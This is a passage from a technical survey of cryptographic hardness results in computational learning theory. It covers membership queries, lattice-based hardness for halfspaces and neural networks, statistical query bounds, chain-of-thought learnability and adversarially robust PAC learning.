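In the attack on public-key encryption, the attacker can label only the ciphertexts she made herself. She cannot answer a learner's membership query on any other ciphertext, because she would have to decrypt it, which is what she is trying to learn to do. The attack on pseudorandom functions does not have this weakness.

This is an obstacle because queries can make a hard class easy to learn. In the scheme that Kearns and Valiant use for Blum integers, encryption is essentially squaring modulo N, and decryption returns one particular square root out of four. Take the Blum integer N = 77 = 7 · 11. An attacker squares 2 to get 4, requests the decryption of 4, and receives 9, which is another square root because 9² = 81 ≡ 4 (mod 77). Since 9² and 2² are equal modulo 77, their difference is a multiple of 77, and it factors as (9 − 2)(9 + 2)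 = 7 · 11, which reveals the secret primes. A membership query returns only the last bit of the root, but last bits are enough to recover the whole root by the result of Alexi and colleagues, the same result that makes the class hard to learn from random examples. A learner with membership queries can therefore factor N, reconstruct the private key and output the target exactly.

*When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Kharitonov, extends the hardness argument to learners that can make membership queries. A membership query to a decryption function is a request for a decryption, so the proof starts from an encryption scheme that is secure even against attackers who can make such requests. The attacker runs the learner and forwards its membership queries to the decryption oracle. For each random example, she encrypts a random bit and gives the learner the ciphertext labeled with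 that bit. She then asks the learner to label the challenge ciphertext and repeats its answer. If the learner's error is at most 1/4, she decrypts the challenge correctly with probability at least 3/4, but if the scheme is secure, that probability can be only negligibly more than 1/2.

This argument only requires the scheme to resist decryption requests made before the challenge appears. Angluin and Kharitonov also consider a learner that may keep making queries after seeing the input it must label, as long as it doesn't query that input. Cube-root encryption would fail in this setting, because an attacker challenged to decrypt 13 could request the decryption of 49, receive 14 and halve it. Angluin and Kharitonov show that their hard classes stay hard for this learner by using an encryption scheme by Dolev, Dwork and Naor that is secure against such attacks.

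Naor and Yung built the first scheme with the necessary security, assuming that quadratic residues are hard to recognise. Later refinements made each of Kearns and Valiant's three assumptions sufficient on its own. Combined with the technique of supplying repeated squares, these schemes show that membership queries do not make Boolean formulas or constant-depth threshold circuits learnable.

Angluin had found an efficient algorithm that learns single finite automata with membership queries, so for this class, under the cryptographic assumptions, queries make an infeasible problem feasible. The reduction from formulas to automata fails when queries are allowed because the learner can query a string whose successive copies of x do not match, and the attacker does not know how the target automaton labels such a string. A polynomial-size automaton cannot in general check that all the copies agree,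 but several automata together can, if every one must accept. Mismatched strings then always have the label 0, so the attacker can answer the queries. Intersections of automata are therefore hard to learn even with queries. Single automata become hard again if the learner may query only strings whose copies match.

Formulas that use each variable at most three times are as hard to learn as formulas in general, even with queries. Angluin and Kharitonov show this by converting an arbitrary formula into one of this kind. They replace each occurrence of a variable with its own copy, then add a cycle of implications (the first copy implies the second, the second implies the third, and so on back to the first) that forces all the copies to be equal. Each copy appears once in place of the original variable and twice in the cycle. Formulas that use each variable only once can be learned efficiently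 with queries.

### Signatures that make queries useless

Decryption appears to be too complicated for CNF formulas, which are conjunctions of clauses. Angluin and Kharitonov use digital signatures to reach a weaker conclusion about them. They extend each input x with a signature on x and a step-by-step record of the signature check. The new target labels the extended input 1 only if the original formula labels x 1 and the record shows a valid signature. A CNF formula can express this because checking the record means checking many small conditions that must all hold.

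Suppose some learner succeeds on these signed targets using queries. Someone who has only random examples of the original formula can generate a signing key, sign each example and run this learner. She answers the learner's query with the known label if it contains a valid signature on an example she has seen, and with 0 otherwise. Her answer can be wrong only if the learner has produced a valid signature on a new input, which would be a forgery. So she learns the original formula from random examples alone.

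If some one-way function is hard for polynomial-size circuits to invert, then CNF formulas are either not learnable even with queries, or learnable without them, at least when the formula and the input distribution have polynomial-size descriptions. The same is true of DNF formulas. The proof does not establish which alternative holds for either class. It relies on distributions of signed inputs that the learner cannot sample on its own because it lacks the signing key, so Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries might help with CNF and DNF formulas when the learner can sample the distribution itself.

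### What the argument requires

Every proof that a class is hard requires three premises: the concept class contains the function that the secret key defines, the attacker can simulate the learner's examples without knowing the key, and the predictor runs in polynomial time.

The learner's guarantee applies only if the class contains the function. An attacker who ran the lion algorithm on examples of a pseudorandom function would get a useless conjunction and learn nothing about the key. It is less obvious that this condition can also fail for a one-way function with no private key. If the function is one-to-one, the attacker can compute pairs (f(x), x) and use them as examples of the inverse. But no one has a small circuit for the inverse, so it need not belong to any class that a learner could handle. In public-key encryption, the private key makes the inverse simple. Kearns and Valiant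 needed specific problems such as factoring because the general assumption that some public-key scheme exists guarantees that decryption has polynomial-size circuits, but not that it has polynomial-size formulas.

If an eavesdropper cannot simulate labelled examples, a cipher can be perfectly secure even when its decryption function is trivial to learn from them. A one-time pad, for example, masks a single n-bit message by flipping each bit where the key has a 1. The ciphertext alone reveals nothing about the message, but one labelled example, a ciphertext paired with its message, reveals the key and therefore the entire decryption function. The cipher is secure only because the eavesdropper cannot obtain such an example.

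In the proof based on quadratic residues, the attacker can directly simulate only half of the examples. She gets residues by squaring random numbers. She could get non-residues by multiplying those squares by one fixed non-residue, but she cannot recognise one, so Kearns and Valiant have her guess. She picks from the numbers that pass a quick test, which discards half of all numbers. Half of those that remain are non-residues. If she guesses wrongly, the learner receives residues labelled as non-residues, and the predictor it outputs may be worthless. She therefore repeats the run with new guesses and tests each predictor. She measures its accuracy on residues directly. For non-residues, she checks how often it outputs 1 on all the numbers that pass the quick test. If this share is close to one half, the predictor is about as accurate on non-residues as on residues.

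Hardness under a distribution that nobody can sample may have no practical meaning. Blanc and colleagues construct a class of functions that is hard to learn under arbitrary distributions but easy under any distribution that can be sampled efficiently. Each function in the class equals a pseudorandom function on a large set H and is 0 elsewhere. Membership of H is easy to check, but any efficient sampler that hits H often must land mostly on a small number of points. A learner can therefore memorise the labels it sees, answer 0 everywhere else and be right nearly all the time. An efficient learner that worked under arbitrary distributions would break the pseudorandom function. The existence of such sets is conjectured, and Blanc and colleagues prove that it holds relative to a random oracle. Hardness results based on public-key encryption avoid the sampling problem, because the attacker can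 sample the hard distribution by encrypting random bits.

The last premise, that the predictor runs in polynomial time, rules out a trick that would make almost everything learnable. For the family with 128-bit keys, a learner could collect 1,870 examples and immediately output a predictor that tries every key until one fits those examples, then uses that key to label the new input. The learner would run in a fraction of a second, and its predictor would be accurate. But labelling a single input could take 2^128 trials, so an attacker who obtained the predictor would be no closer to breaking the cipher.

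## Which classes are hard to learn, and under which assumptions

A cryptographic primitive makes a concept class hard to learn only if the class contains the functions that the secret keys define. Researchers have therefore looked for secure primitives whose keyed functions are as simple as possible, and have progressed from large circuits to a single neuron. Hardness results for simpler classes usually require a stronger assumption, noisy labels or an artificial input distribution.

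### Constant-depth circuits

Linial, Mansour and Nisan showed in 1989 that constant-depth circuits are almost efficiently learnable under the uniform distribution. These circuits have a fixed number of layers of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and each gate may take any number of inputs. Every function on n bits is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity indicates whether an odd number of the bits in some set are 1. For a constant-depth circuit, nearly all the weight falls on parities of few bits. The learner estimates the weights of these parities from random examples and adds up the weighted parities. For circuits of depth D, Servedio gives the running time as n^O((log(n/α))^D), which grows only a little faster than a polynomial.

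Kharitonov proved in 1993 that this algorithm is close to the best possible, assuming that factoring n-bit Blum integers takes time 2^(n^c) for some constant c > 0 (as stated in *Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Monotone Functions*, Dachman-Soled, Lee and colleagues, 2009). If this assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm learns constant-depth circuits under the uniform distribution, even with membership queries.

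The assumption has to be this strong because constant-depth circuits can run only a tiny cipher. Suppose the secret Blum integer has ℓ = (log n)⁴ bits, few enough for a constant-depth circuit of size polynomial in n to do the necessary arithmetic. If factoring takes time 2^(ℓ^(1/3)), an attack takes 2^((log n)^(4/3)), which exceeds every polynomial in n. But if factoring took only ℓ^(log ℓ), which is also superpolynomial in ℓ, an attack would take less than n steps for large n. Circuits of majority gates can run full-size pseudorandom functions. For these, Naor and Reingold needed only five layers and the assumption that factoring Blum integers takes superpolynomial time.

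Circuits remain hard to learn accurately even without "not" gates. Such circuits are monotone, meaning that changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. A simple algorithm learns any monotone function with accuracy 1/2 + Ω(1/√n) under the uniform distribution, but Dachman-Soled and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm does much better on polynomial-size monotone circuits, even with queries. They begin with a function that outputs 0 on strings with fewer than n/2 ones, 1 on strings with more, and pseudorandom values on strings with exactly n/2. Only about a 1/√n fraction of strings have exactly n/2 ones, so the function is only slightly hard to predict. They then combine its values on many independent inputs, which lowers the achievable accuracy almost to 1/2.

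### Intersections of halfspaces

A single halfspace is easy to learn from exact labels, because finding a flat boundary that fits the examples is a linear programming problem. An intersection of k halfspaces labels an input 1 exactly when all k halfspaces do, so the inputs labeled 1 form a region with up to k flat sides. In *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, Klivans and Sherstov gave the first hardness result for improper learners of this class.

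One of their two proofs uses Regev's LWE encryption scheme, in which decryption depends on whether v = b − ⟨a,s⟩ is near 0 or near q/2 modulo q. Before reduction modulo q, the values of v that decrypt to 0 and those that decrypt to 1 form polynomially many alternating intervals. A quadratic inequality such as (v − μ)² > r² excludes one interval around μ, so the decryption function is the conjunction of one such inequality for each interval that decrypts to 0.

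These inequalities are quadratic in the input bits, but halfspaces are linear, so the attacker adds the product of every pair of bits to the input, much as Kearns and Valiant added repeated squares. Each inequality then becomes a halfspace. The products are needed because the decryption functions include parities, which no intersection of polynomially many halfspaces can compute. Padding the input with zeros raises the dimension without adding halfspaces, so the result holds for n^c halfspaces in n dimensions, for every constant c > 0. An efficient learner for these intersections, or for two-layer networks of majority gates, would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm that approximates the shortest vector in any lattice to within a factor of about n^1.5.

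### A lattice reduction, step by step

Tiegel (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, reaches far fewer halfspaces by doing without the encryption scheme. The proof starts from a continuous version of LWE that Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced. Each sample consists of a random Gaussian vector x in n dimensions and the number

z = γ⟨w,x⟩ + e mod 1,

where w is a secret vector of length 1, γ is at least 2√n and e is a small Gaussian error. An algorithm that can tell such samples from pairs with a uniformly random z would yield a quantum algorithm for the lattice problems. An attacker who has a learner for intersections of halfspaces proceeds roughly as follows.

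1. She labels x with 1 if z is near 0 and with 0 if z is near 1/2, and discards all other samples. If the samples are genuine, the vectors with the label 1 lie in thin parallel slabs at right angles to w, spaced 1/γ apart, and the vectors with the label 0 lie in slabs halfway between them. If z was random, the labels are coin tosses.
2. She can ignore all but the central 2n+1 slabs of each kind. The others contain an exponentially small share of the samples, so she will almost certainly never see one.
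3. For each slab with the label 0, some quadratic polynomial in ⟨w,x⟩ is negative on that slab and positive on all the others. Multiplying t of these gives a polynomial of degree 2t that is negative on exactly t slabs. With k = (2n+1)/t such polynomials, x has the label 1 if and only if all k are positive. She does not know the polynomials, but the proof requires only that they exist.
4. She replaces x with the list of all products of up to 2t of its coordinates, which has about N = n^(2t) entries. Each polynomial is a linear function of this list, so the labels now follow an intersection of k halfspaces in N dimensions.
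5. She trains the learner on half of the examples and tests its predictor on the other half. If the error is clearly below 1/2, she concludes that the samples are genuine.

A larger t reduces the number of halfspaces but increases the number of dimensions. For n = 100, there are 201 slabs to exclude. With t = 1, the attacker needs 201 halfspaces in about 10⁴ dimensions, and with t = 3, 67 halfspaces in about 10¹² dimensions. With t = 67, three halfspaces would be enough, but they would need more than 10^268 dimensions.

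Whatever the choice, k · log N is about 4n log n. Tiegel assumes that no quantum algorithm solves the lattice problems in time 2^o(n), and no known algorithm violates this assumption. A learner must then take time at least N^Ω(k/(log k + log log N)), which exceeds every polynomial once k grows faster than log log N. Even under this assumption, Klivans and Sherstov's padding argument cannot go below about log N halfspaces, but their result for n^c halfspaces needs only the milder assumption that the lattice problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

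This method cannot prove hardness for intersections of a constant number of halfspaces. A single polynomial of degree O(k) separates the two kinds of slab in the hard examples, so linear programming can learn these examples in time N^O(k). For intersections of two halfspaces and arbitrary inputs, nobody has found either an efficient improper learner or evidence that none exists. Proper learning of these intersections is NP-hard, even if the learner may output an intersection of any constant number of halfspaces.

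### DNF formulas and small neural networks

DNF formulas with a constant number of conjunctions can be learned efficiently by the same expansion that works for three. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) proves that DNF formulas become hard to learn once the number of conjunctions grows with n, however slowly.

Some hardness results assume that local pseudorandom generators, which Goldreich proposed, are secure. Such a generator stretches a secret seed of n random bits into a longer string. It computes each output bit by applying a fixed rule to k seed bits, whose positions are random and public. One well-known candidate has k = 5 and outputs b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄b₅ modulo 2. The assumption is that for every polynomial output length, there is a constant k and a rule for which the output is indistinguishable from random bits.

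In the corresponding learning problem, the input is a list of positions, the label is the output bit they produce, and the seed defines the target. Each position is encoded as a block of n bits with a single 1. The statement "the first listed seed bit is 1" is then a conjunction, because it holds exactly when the first block has a 0 at every position where the seed has a 0. The candidate rule outputs 1 for 16 of the 32 combinations of five bits. Each combination is a conjunction of five such statements, so the target is a DNF formula with 16 conjunctions. An attacker with a learner for such formulas can recognise the generator's output by training the learner on part of a string and testing it on the rest.

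If the learner needs n¹⁰ examples, the generator must produce more than n¹⁰ bits, which may require a larger k. But k is still a constant, and so is the number of conjunctions, which is at most 2^k, so any number that grows with n eventually exceeds it. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns the formula into a conjunction of clauses, each of which is a halfspace, so intersections of any growing number of halfspaces are also hard to learn. Daniely and Vardi prove the same for neural networks with a growing number of hidden neurons.

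The inputs in these proofs do not resemble natural data. Daniely and Vardi also proved that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn when the inputs are Gaussian vectors. Their neurons are ReLUs, which output a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each Gaussian coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the network can convert the signs to random bits and compute a function of them that is hard to learn under the uniform distribution. A ReLU network cannot jump from 0 to 1, so it converts coordinates very close to 0 incorrectly. Extra neurons set the output to 0 in those cases, so the learner gains no information from the incorrect values.

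Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, derived the same conclusion from the assumed hardness of learning with rounding. This variant of LWE rounds ⟨a,s⟩ to a coarser scale instead of adding a random error. The rounded value is a fixed function of a, so the network's labels are exact.

### A single halfspace with noisy labels

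Noise can make even one halfspace hard to learn. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) proves this in the agnostic setting, using the same alternating slabs.

With exact labels, a single polynomial that changes sign between every pair of neighbouring slabs would need degree about 4n. The list of products would have about n^(4n) entries, and writing it down would take longer than solving the lattice problem. If the labels may be noisy, the polynomial doesn't have to fit most of the slabs. For γ = 2√n, only about 10√n boundaries between slabs lie within three standard deviations of the centre. A polynomial of degree 10√n can label every example there correctly, and the slabs farther out hold only about 0.3% of the examples. A single halfspace in N = n^(10√n) dimensions therefore agrees with 99.7% of the labels. A learner that runs in time polynomial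 in N takes time 2^O(√n log n), far less than the lattice problems are presumed to require.

Daniely had reached a similar conclusion in 2016 from an assumption about random systems of parity constraints. According to Servedio, that assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can beat guessing by a noticeable margin, even if some halfspace correctly labels all but an arbitrarily small constant fraction of the examples. The difficulty depends on the pattern of the noise as well as its amount. If each label flips independently with the same probability below 1/2, an algorithm by Blum and colleagues learns halfspaces in polynomial time, but in the hard cases all the errors fall in the outer slabs.

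### The single periodic neuron

For one very simple function, a small change in the noise decides whether learning is feasible. A periodic neuron computes

cos(2πγ⟨w,x⟩)

for a secret vector w of length 1. Its output is a real number, so the learner tries to predict it with a smaller average squared error than the best constant guess. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied it on Gaussian inputs.

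If the outputs contain errors of size 1/p(n), for some polynomial p, no efficient algorithm can learn the neuron unless the lattice problems have efficient quantum algorithms. In the proof, the attacker takes a continuous LWE sample (x, z) and computes cos(2πz). This equals cos(2π(γ⟨w,x⟩ + e)), which is a slightly noisy output of the neuron on input x.

If the errors are exponentially small, the neuron is easy to learn from n+1 examples. Let zᵢ = arccos(yᵢ)/2π, where yᵢ is the output on xᵢ. The cosine hides a sign and a whole number of periods, so

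γ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ = sᵢzᵢ + kᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 or −1 and kᵢ is an integer. Any n+1 vectors in n dimensions satisfy a relation λ₁x₁ + … + λₙ₊₁xₙ₊₁ = 0, whose coefficients the learner can compute. Combining the equations in the same way removes w and leaves

Σ λᵢzᵢsᵢ + Σ λᵢkᵢ = 0.

The learner has the numbers λᵢzᵢ and λᵢ and must find the small integers sᵢ and kᵢ. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) lattice reduction algorithm finds such integer relations in polynomial time if the numbers are accurate to polynomially many digits. The learner then solves a system of linear equations for w. With errors of size 1/p(n), only about log n digits of each number are correct, and too many false relations fit them.

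### Statistical query learners

A statistical query learner submits a function φ(x, label) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ, and receives the average of φ over the data to within τ, without seeing individual examples. Estimating such an average takes about 1/τ² examples, so an efficient learner may use only polynomially small tolerances. Kearns introduced the model because these learners can tolerate random flips in the labels. Most known learning algorithms have a version that works this way, including gradient descent if it averages its gradients over many examples.

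In this model, one can prove lower bounds without unproven assumptions. For example, different parities are uncorrelated under the uniform distribution, so for any query φ, at most 1/τ² of them give an average more than τ away from a common value. An oracle can therefore answer each query with its common value and rule out at most 1/τ² parities. For 128-bit inputs and τ = 0.001, each query removes at most a million of the 3.4 × 10³⁸ candidates, so the learner needs more than 10³² queries to identify the target.

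Tiegel's slabs yield a similar bound for intersections of k halfspaces in N dimensions. The learner must use either tolerances as small as N^(−Ω(k)) or exponentially many queries. This bound covers any number of halfspaces that grows with N, whereas the lattice argument needs more than log log N halfspaces. It also suggests a minimum running time for each constant k, close to that of the N^O(k) algorithm for the same examples. Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka prove a superpolynomial bound for ReLU networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs.

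Statistical query lower bounds do not cover algorithms that use individual examples exactly. Parities and the periodic neuron are both hard for statistical query learners, but without noise, Gaussian elimination learns parities quickly and LLL learns the periodic neuron quickly. Both methods fail once the data contain moderate noise. Statistical query bounds have therefore been a better guide to the hardness of noisy problems than of noiseless ones.

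### Easy, hard and open classes

The table covers improper learners. "Exact" means noiseless labels or outputs, and "hard" means no polynomial-time learner exists if the assumption in the last column is true.

| Class | Inputs and labels | Status | Algorithm or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One halfspace | Any inputs, exact | Easy | Linear programming |
| One halfspace | Any inputs, independent random flips | Easy | Statistical queries |
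| Parities | Any inputs, exact | Easy | Gaussian elimination |
| DNF with a constant number of conjunctions | Any inputs, exact | Easy | Expansion into clauses |
| Periodic neuron | Gaussian, exponentially small errors | Easy | LLL |
| Polynomial-size circuits, even monotone | Uniform, exact, queries allowed | Hard | One-way functions exist |
| Constant-depth circuits | Uniform, exact, queries allowed | Hard | Factoring Blum integers takes time 2^(n^c) |
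| Intersections of n^c halfspaces | Any inputs, exact | Hard | Lattice problems take superpolynomial time |
| Intersections of more than order log log n halfspaces | Any inputs, exact | Hard | Lattice problems take exponential time |
| DNF with a growing number of conjunctions | Any inputs, exact | Hard | Local pseudorandom generators exist |
| ReLU networks with two hidden layers | Gaussian, exact | Hard | Local generators exist, or learning with rounding is hard |
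| One halfspace | Any inputs, agnostic | Hard | Lattice problems take close to exponential time |
| Periodic neuron | Gaussian, errors of size 1/p(n) | Hard | Lattice problems take superpolynomial time |
| Parities | Uniform, independent random flips | Open, widely believed hard | Fastest algorithm takes 2^O(n/log n) |
| Intersections of two halfspaces | Any inputs, exact | Open | No efficient algorithm or evidence of hardness |
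| Polynomial-size DNF | Uniform, exact, no queries | Open | Fastest algorithm takes n^O(log n) |
| Functions of log n unknown bits | Uniform, exact, no queries | Open | Fastest algorithm takes about n^(0.6 log n) |

The last two rows are linked because every function of log n bits has a polynomial-size DNF formula. Both classes are easy to learn with membership queries under the uniform distribution, and Jackson's algorithm does this for DNF.

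### Training data that show the steps

A learner that sees the intermediate steps of a computation, as well as its result, can sometimes easily learn a class that is hard to learn from results alone. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect for chain-of-thought data, in which each training example for a language model includes the reasoning that leads to the answer. In the paper's model, a halfspace maps the last n bits of a string to one new bit, which is appended to the string. This step is repeated T times, and the final bit is the answer.

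The VC dimension of the resulting class is at most of order n², so polynomially many questions and answers are enough to determine a good predictor. But learning from the answers alone is hard under cryptographic assumptions. If the data also includes the steps, each step is a labelled example of the same halfspace, which linear programming can learn.

The advantage can disappear if the steps come from two sources. Suppose two halfspaces give the same answer to every question but reach it by different steps, and the question determines which of them supplies the steps. Even if each training example identifies its source, the learner can learn each halfspace only on the questions that halfspace handled, and it can't determine which of its two predictors to use for a new question. Joshi and colleagues prove that even weak learning can then be infeasible. Their result holds once T grows with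 n at all if the assumption is about local pseudorandom generators, and once T grows slightly faster than log n · log log n if it is about lattice problems.

The class remains hard only if the rule that assigns questions to sources is hard to learn. A learner that may give two answers to each question can always succeed, because one of its predictors is probably right. Mixing the sources without labels can also make learning infeasible, even when a few examples from one source would have been enough. If the learner can instead choose which questions to send to each source, it can learn efficiently, and the number of worked solutions it needs from each source does not depend on the target error.

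### What must be assumed

Some of these results might be provable from weaker assumptions, ideally from P ≠ NP. Average-case hardness, however, requires at least the existence of one-way functions. Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proved in 1993 that if one-way functions didn't exist, random targets on samplable inputs would be efficiently learnable.

The family with 128-bit keys shows why. Let g take a key s and 1,870 inputs, and return the inputs together with their labels under F_s. This function is easy to compute, and anyone who inverts it obtains a key that fits all the examples. Such a key almost certainly predicts new labels well, so an efficient method of inverting g would give an efficient learner. If learning fails for a noticeable share of keys, g is hard to invert on a noticeable share of inputs, and a standard construction turns any such function into a fully one-way function.

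This argument does not apply to worst-case hardness, which might follow from P ≠ NP without any cryptography. In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found an obstacle to proving this, as *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) recounts. The natural approach is to solve an NP-complete problem by querying a hypothetical improper learner. If such a proof fixed all its queries in advance, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP, and most theorists believe that it never stops growing. A proof that chose its queries in a constant number of rounds would convert any average-case hard problem in NP into a one-way function, which nobody knows how to do.

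Blanc and colleagues avoid the obstacle by limiting the number of examples. Their class has one target for each logical formula φ with n variables. On the input (φ, i), the target outputs the i-th bit of an error-correcting encoding of the first assignment that satisfies φ. It outputs 0 on all other inputs. The class has VC dimension 1. A single example of the form (φ, i) reveals φ, from which a learner with unlimited time can compute the assignment.

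Suppose an efficient learner needed only order log n examples. To decide whether φ has a satisfying assignment, one could draw that many random positions i and run the learner on every possible labelling of them. There are only polynomially many labellings, and if φ is satisfiable, one of them is correct. With that labelling, the learner's predictor gives most bits of the encoding, error correction recovers the assignment, and substituting it into φ confirms it. This would solve an NP-complete problem efficiently. With order n examples, a learner can read most of the encoding directly from the data and so learn in polynomial time.

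This was the first hardness result for improper learners of small circuits to be based on NP-hardness, and it also holds under the uniform distribution. But the problem stops being hard once the learner has more data. This approach therefore cannot yet replace cryptographic results, which rule out efficient learners regardless of how many examples they request.

### How the assumptions have fared

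Some assumptions in this field have already failed. In 2014, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz showed that DNF formulas and intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn under a new conjecture that no efficient algorithm can certify that certain random systems of constraints have no solution. Servedio recounts that Allen and colleagues soon refuted the conjecture with an efficient algorithm. Researchers later derived the main conclusions from better-tested assumptions, including the one about local generators.

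Factoring has no known polynomial-time algorithm on classical computers, but Shor's algorithm would factor integers efficiently on a large quantum computer. Kharitonov's result therefore doesn't extend to quantum learners. Every known algorithm for the lattice problems, classical or quantum, takes exponential time. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a range of lattice problems, but other researchers found an error within days, and Chen withdrew the claim.

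Researchers have also used neural networks to attack LWE directly. *SALSA* (Wenger et al., 2022) trained transformers on LWE samples and recovered binary secrets with mostly zero entries in dimensions up to 128. Its successor, *SALSA PICANTE* (2023), recovered secrets of the same kind in dimensions up to 350, with up to 60 nonzero entries. Standard encryption schemes use secrets with far more nonzero entries in dimensions of 512 and above, so these attacks do not threaten the general assumption that LWE is hard.

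Language models can now find attacks on their own. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the source code of real cryptographic schemes, most of them entries in public standards competitions. An attack counted only if the model's program won the scheme's security game against fresh random keys. Each model broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, and between 6 and 12 of the 142 for which the researchers had found no published practical attack. Two models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of a scheme called SpoC with the same two queries, and Claude Mythos 5 found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a lattice-based encryption scheme.

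These attacks broke particular designs but did not solve the underlying problems. The attack on KINDI used the scheme's responses to decryption requests, so it refutes the argument linking the scheme's security to its assumption but does not show that LWE is easy. Success against weakened versions of a scheme is also a poor predictor of success against the full version. Fluri and colleagues note that the best attacks on the AES cipher take about 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven, and the standard cipher has at least ten rounds.

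Hardness results for learning depend on how the running time of an attack grows with n, so a practical attack at one key size does not refute them. A polynomial-time algorithm for learning with errors (LWE) would refute the assumption behind the lattice-based hardness proofs for halfspaces and the periodic neuron. It would not affect the results for constant-depth circuits or DNF formulas, which rest on unrelated problems.

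## Robust learning with enough data

So far, a learner has only had to label new inputs from the same distribution as its training examples. But an attacker can alter an input before the classifier receives it, for example by imperceptibly changing the pixels of an image. We need to know whether any learner can withstand such changes, given enough examples and unlimited computing time, before we ask whether an efficient learner can.

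### Robust error

The perturbation set U(x) contains the inputs that an attacker may substitute for x. A common choice is every input within distance r of x. The robust error of a classifier h is the probability that a random labelled example (x, y) has some z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y. If U(x) contains only x, this is the ordinary error.

Suppose that x is uniform between −1 and 1, that its true label is 1 when x ≥ 0, and that the attacker can move it by up to 0.1. The true rule has ordinary error 0 but robust error 10%, because the attacker can push any input between −0.1 and 0.1 across 0. No classifier does better, because for any x between −0.2 and 0, the attacker can move both x and x + 0.2 to x + 0.1, although they have different labels. A classifier that always answers 0 is stable, since no alteration changes its output, but its robust error is 50%.

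*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three ways researchers have measured robustness. Prediction change compares h(z) with h(x), so it measures only stability. The corrupted-instance definition compares h(z) with the true label of x, which gives the robust error used here. The error-region definition compares h(z) with the true label of z, so the true rule always has zero error. As *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, altered inputs usually come without labels, so error under the error-region definition is hard to measure. Robust error avoids this problem by assuming that permitted alterations do not change the true label.

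Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, extended the PAC definition to robust error. The learner knows the perturbation set and receives m unaltered labelled examples. A class is robustly PAC learnable if, for every α and δ, some finite m is enough to reach robust error at most α with probability at least 1−δ, whatever the distribution. In the realizable setting, some function in the class has robust error 0. In the agnostic setting, the learner aims for robust error at most α above the lowest in the class.

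### Why a robustly consistent function can fail

In ordinary learning, any function in the class that fits a large enough sample is probably accurate. The counterpart in robust learning is a robustly consistent function, which correctly labels every permitted alteration of every training example. Adversarial training, a widely used defence, approximates the search for such a function by training a network on altered copies of its examples.

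Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 for which this approach fails. For a sample of 100 examples, the construction uses 300 inputs, all labeled 1 and spaced so far apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. The class contains one function for each choice of 100 of these inputs. The function outputs 0 at a single point near each chosen input, called a flaw, and 1 everywhere else. No two functions share a flaw. The class shatters no pair of points, because two flaws of the same function always receive equal labels, two flaws of different functions never both receive 0, and all other points always receive 1.

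Now suppose the examples are drawn uniformly from 200 of the 300 inputs, and the learner isn't told which 200. One function has all its flaws near the other 100 inputs, so its robust error is 0. After 100 examples, the learner has seen at most 100 inputs. Even if it picks a function with no flaws near those, all 100 flaws lie near unseen inputs, at least half of which are among the 200. On average, at least 50 of the 200 inputs have a flaw nearby, so the expected robust error is at least 1/4. Every function in the class still has ordinary error 0, because the flaws lie near the inputs, not on them.

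A larger sample would solve this instance, so the full construction combines one such collection of inputs for each sample size. Functions built for one collection mislabel the inputs of all the others, and the combined class still has VC dimension 1. For every sample size m, there is then a distribution on which a proper learner has robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The perturbation sets are ordinary balls of radius r, so the failure does not require an unusual attacker. The functions are unusual, however, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether practical neural network classes behave the same way.

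An improper learner can easily avoid the problem in the example with 300 inputs by taking a majority vote among any three of the functions. The vote is right everywhere because no two functions are wrong at the same point.

### A vote that depends on few examples

Montasser and colleagues proved that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. Their learner proceeds roughly as follows.

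1. For every group of order d training examples, it finds a function in the class that is robustly consistent with the group.
2. It replaces each training example with all its permitted alterations, keeping the label. There may be infinitely many, so where all the functions from step 1 label several alterations alike, it keeps only one of them.
3. It runs boosting, a procedure that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples that earlier functions got wrong and then adds a function that does well under the new weights. A function with weighted error below 1/3 is always available. Order d altered examples are enough to learn to that accuracy, and a function robustly consistent with their originals fits all of them.
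4. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen functions are right on each alteration. The learner keeps a small selection that still has a correct majority on every alteration, and outputs their vote.

The vote is robustly correct on the whole sample, but so was the single function that failed. Unlike that function, the vote depends on only k of the m examples, namely those in the groups that produced its members. For any fixed choice of k examples, the other m−k act as a fresh test. There are at most m^k choices, so by the same calculation as for conjunctions, with probability at least 1−δ the robust error is at most

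(k ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m−k).

With k = 50, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 4.7%.

The number of functions in the vote depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which is the largest number of functions in the class that can produce every combination of outputs as the input varies. Two partly overlapping intervals produce all four combinations. Three intervals cannot produce all eight, because their six endpoints cut the line into at most seven pieces, so d* = 2 for intervals. For halfspaces d* is of order d, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.

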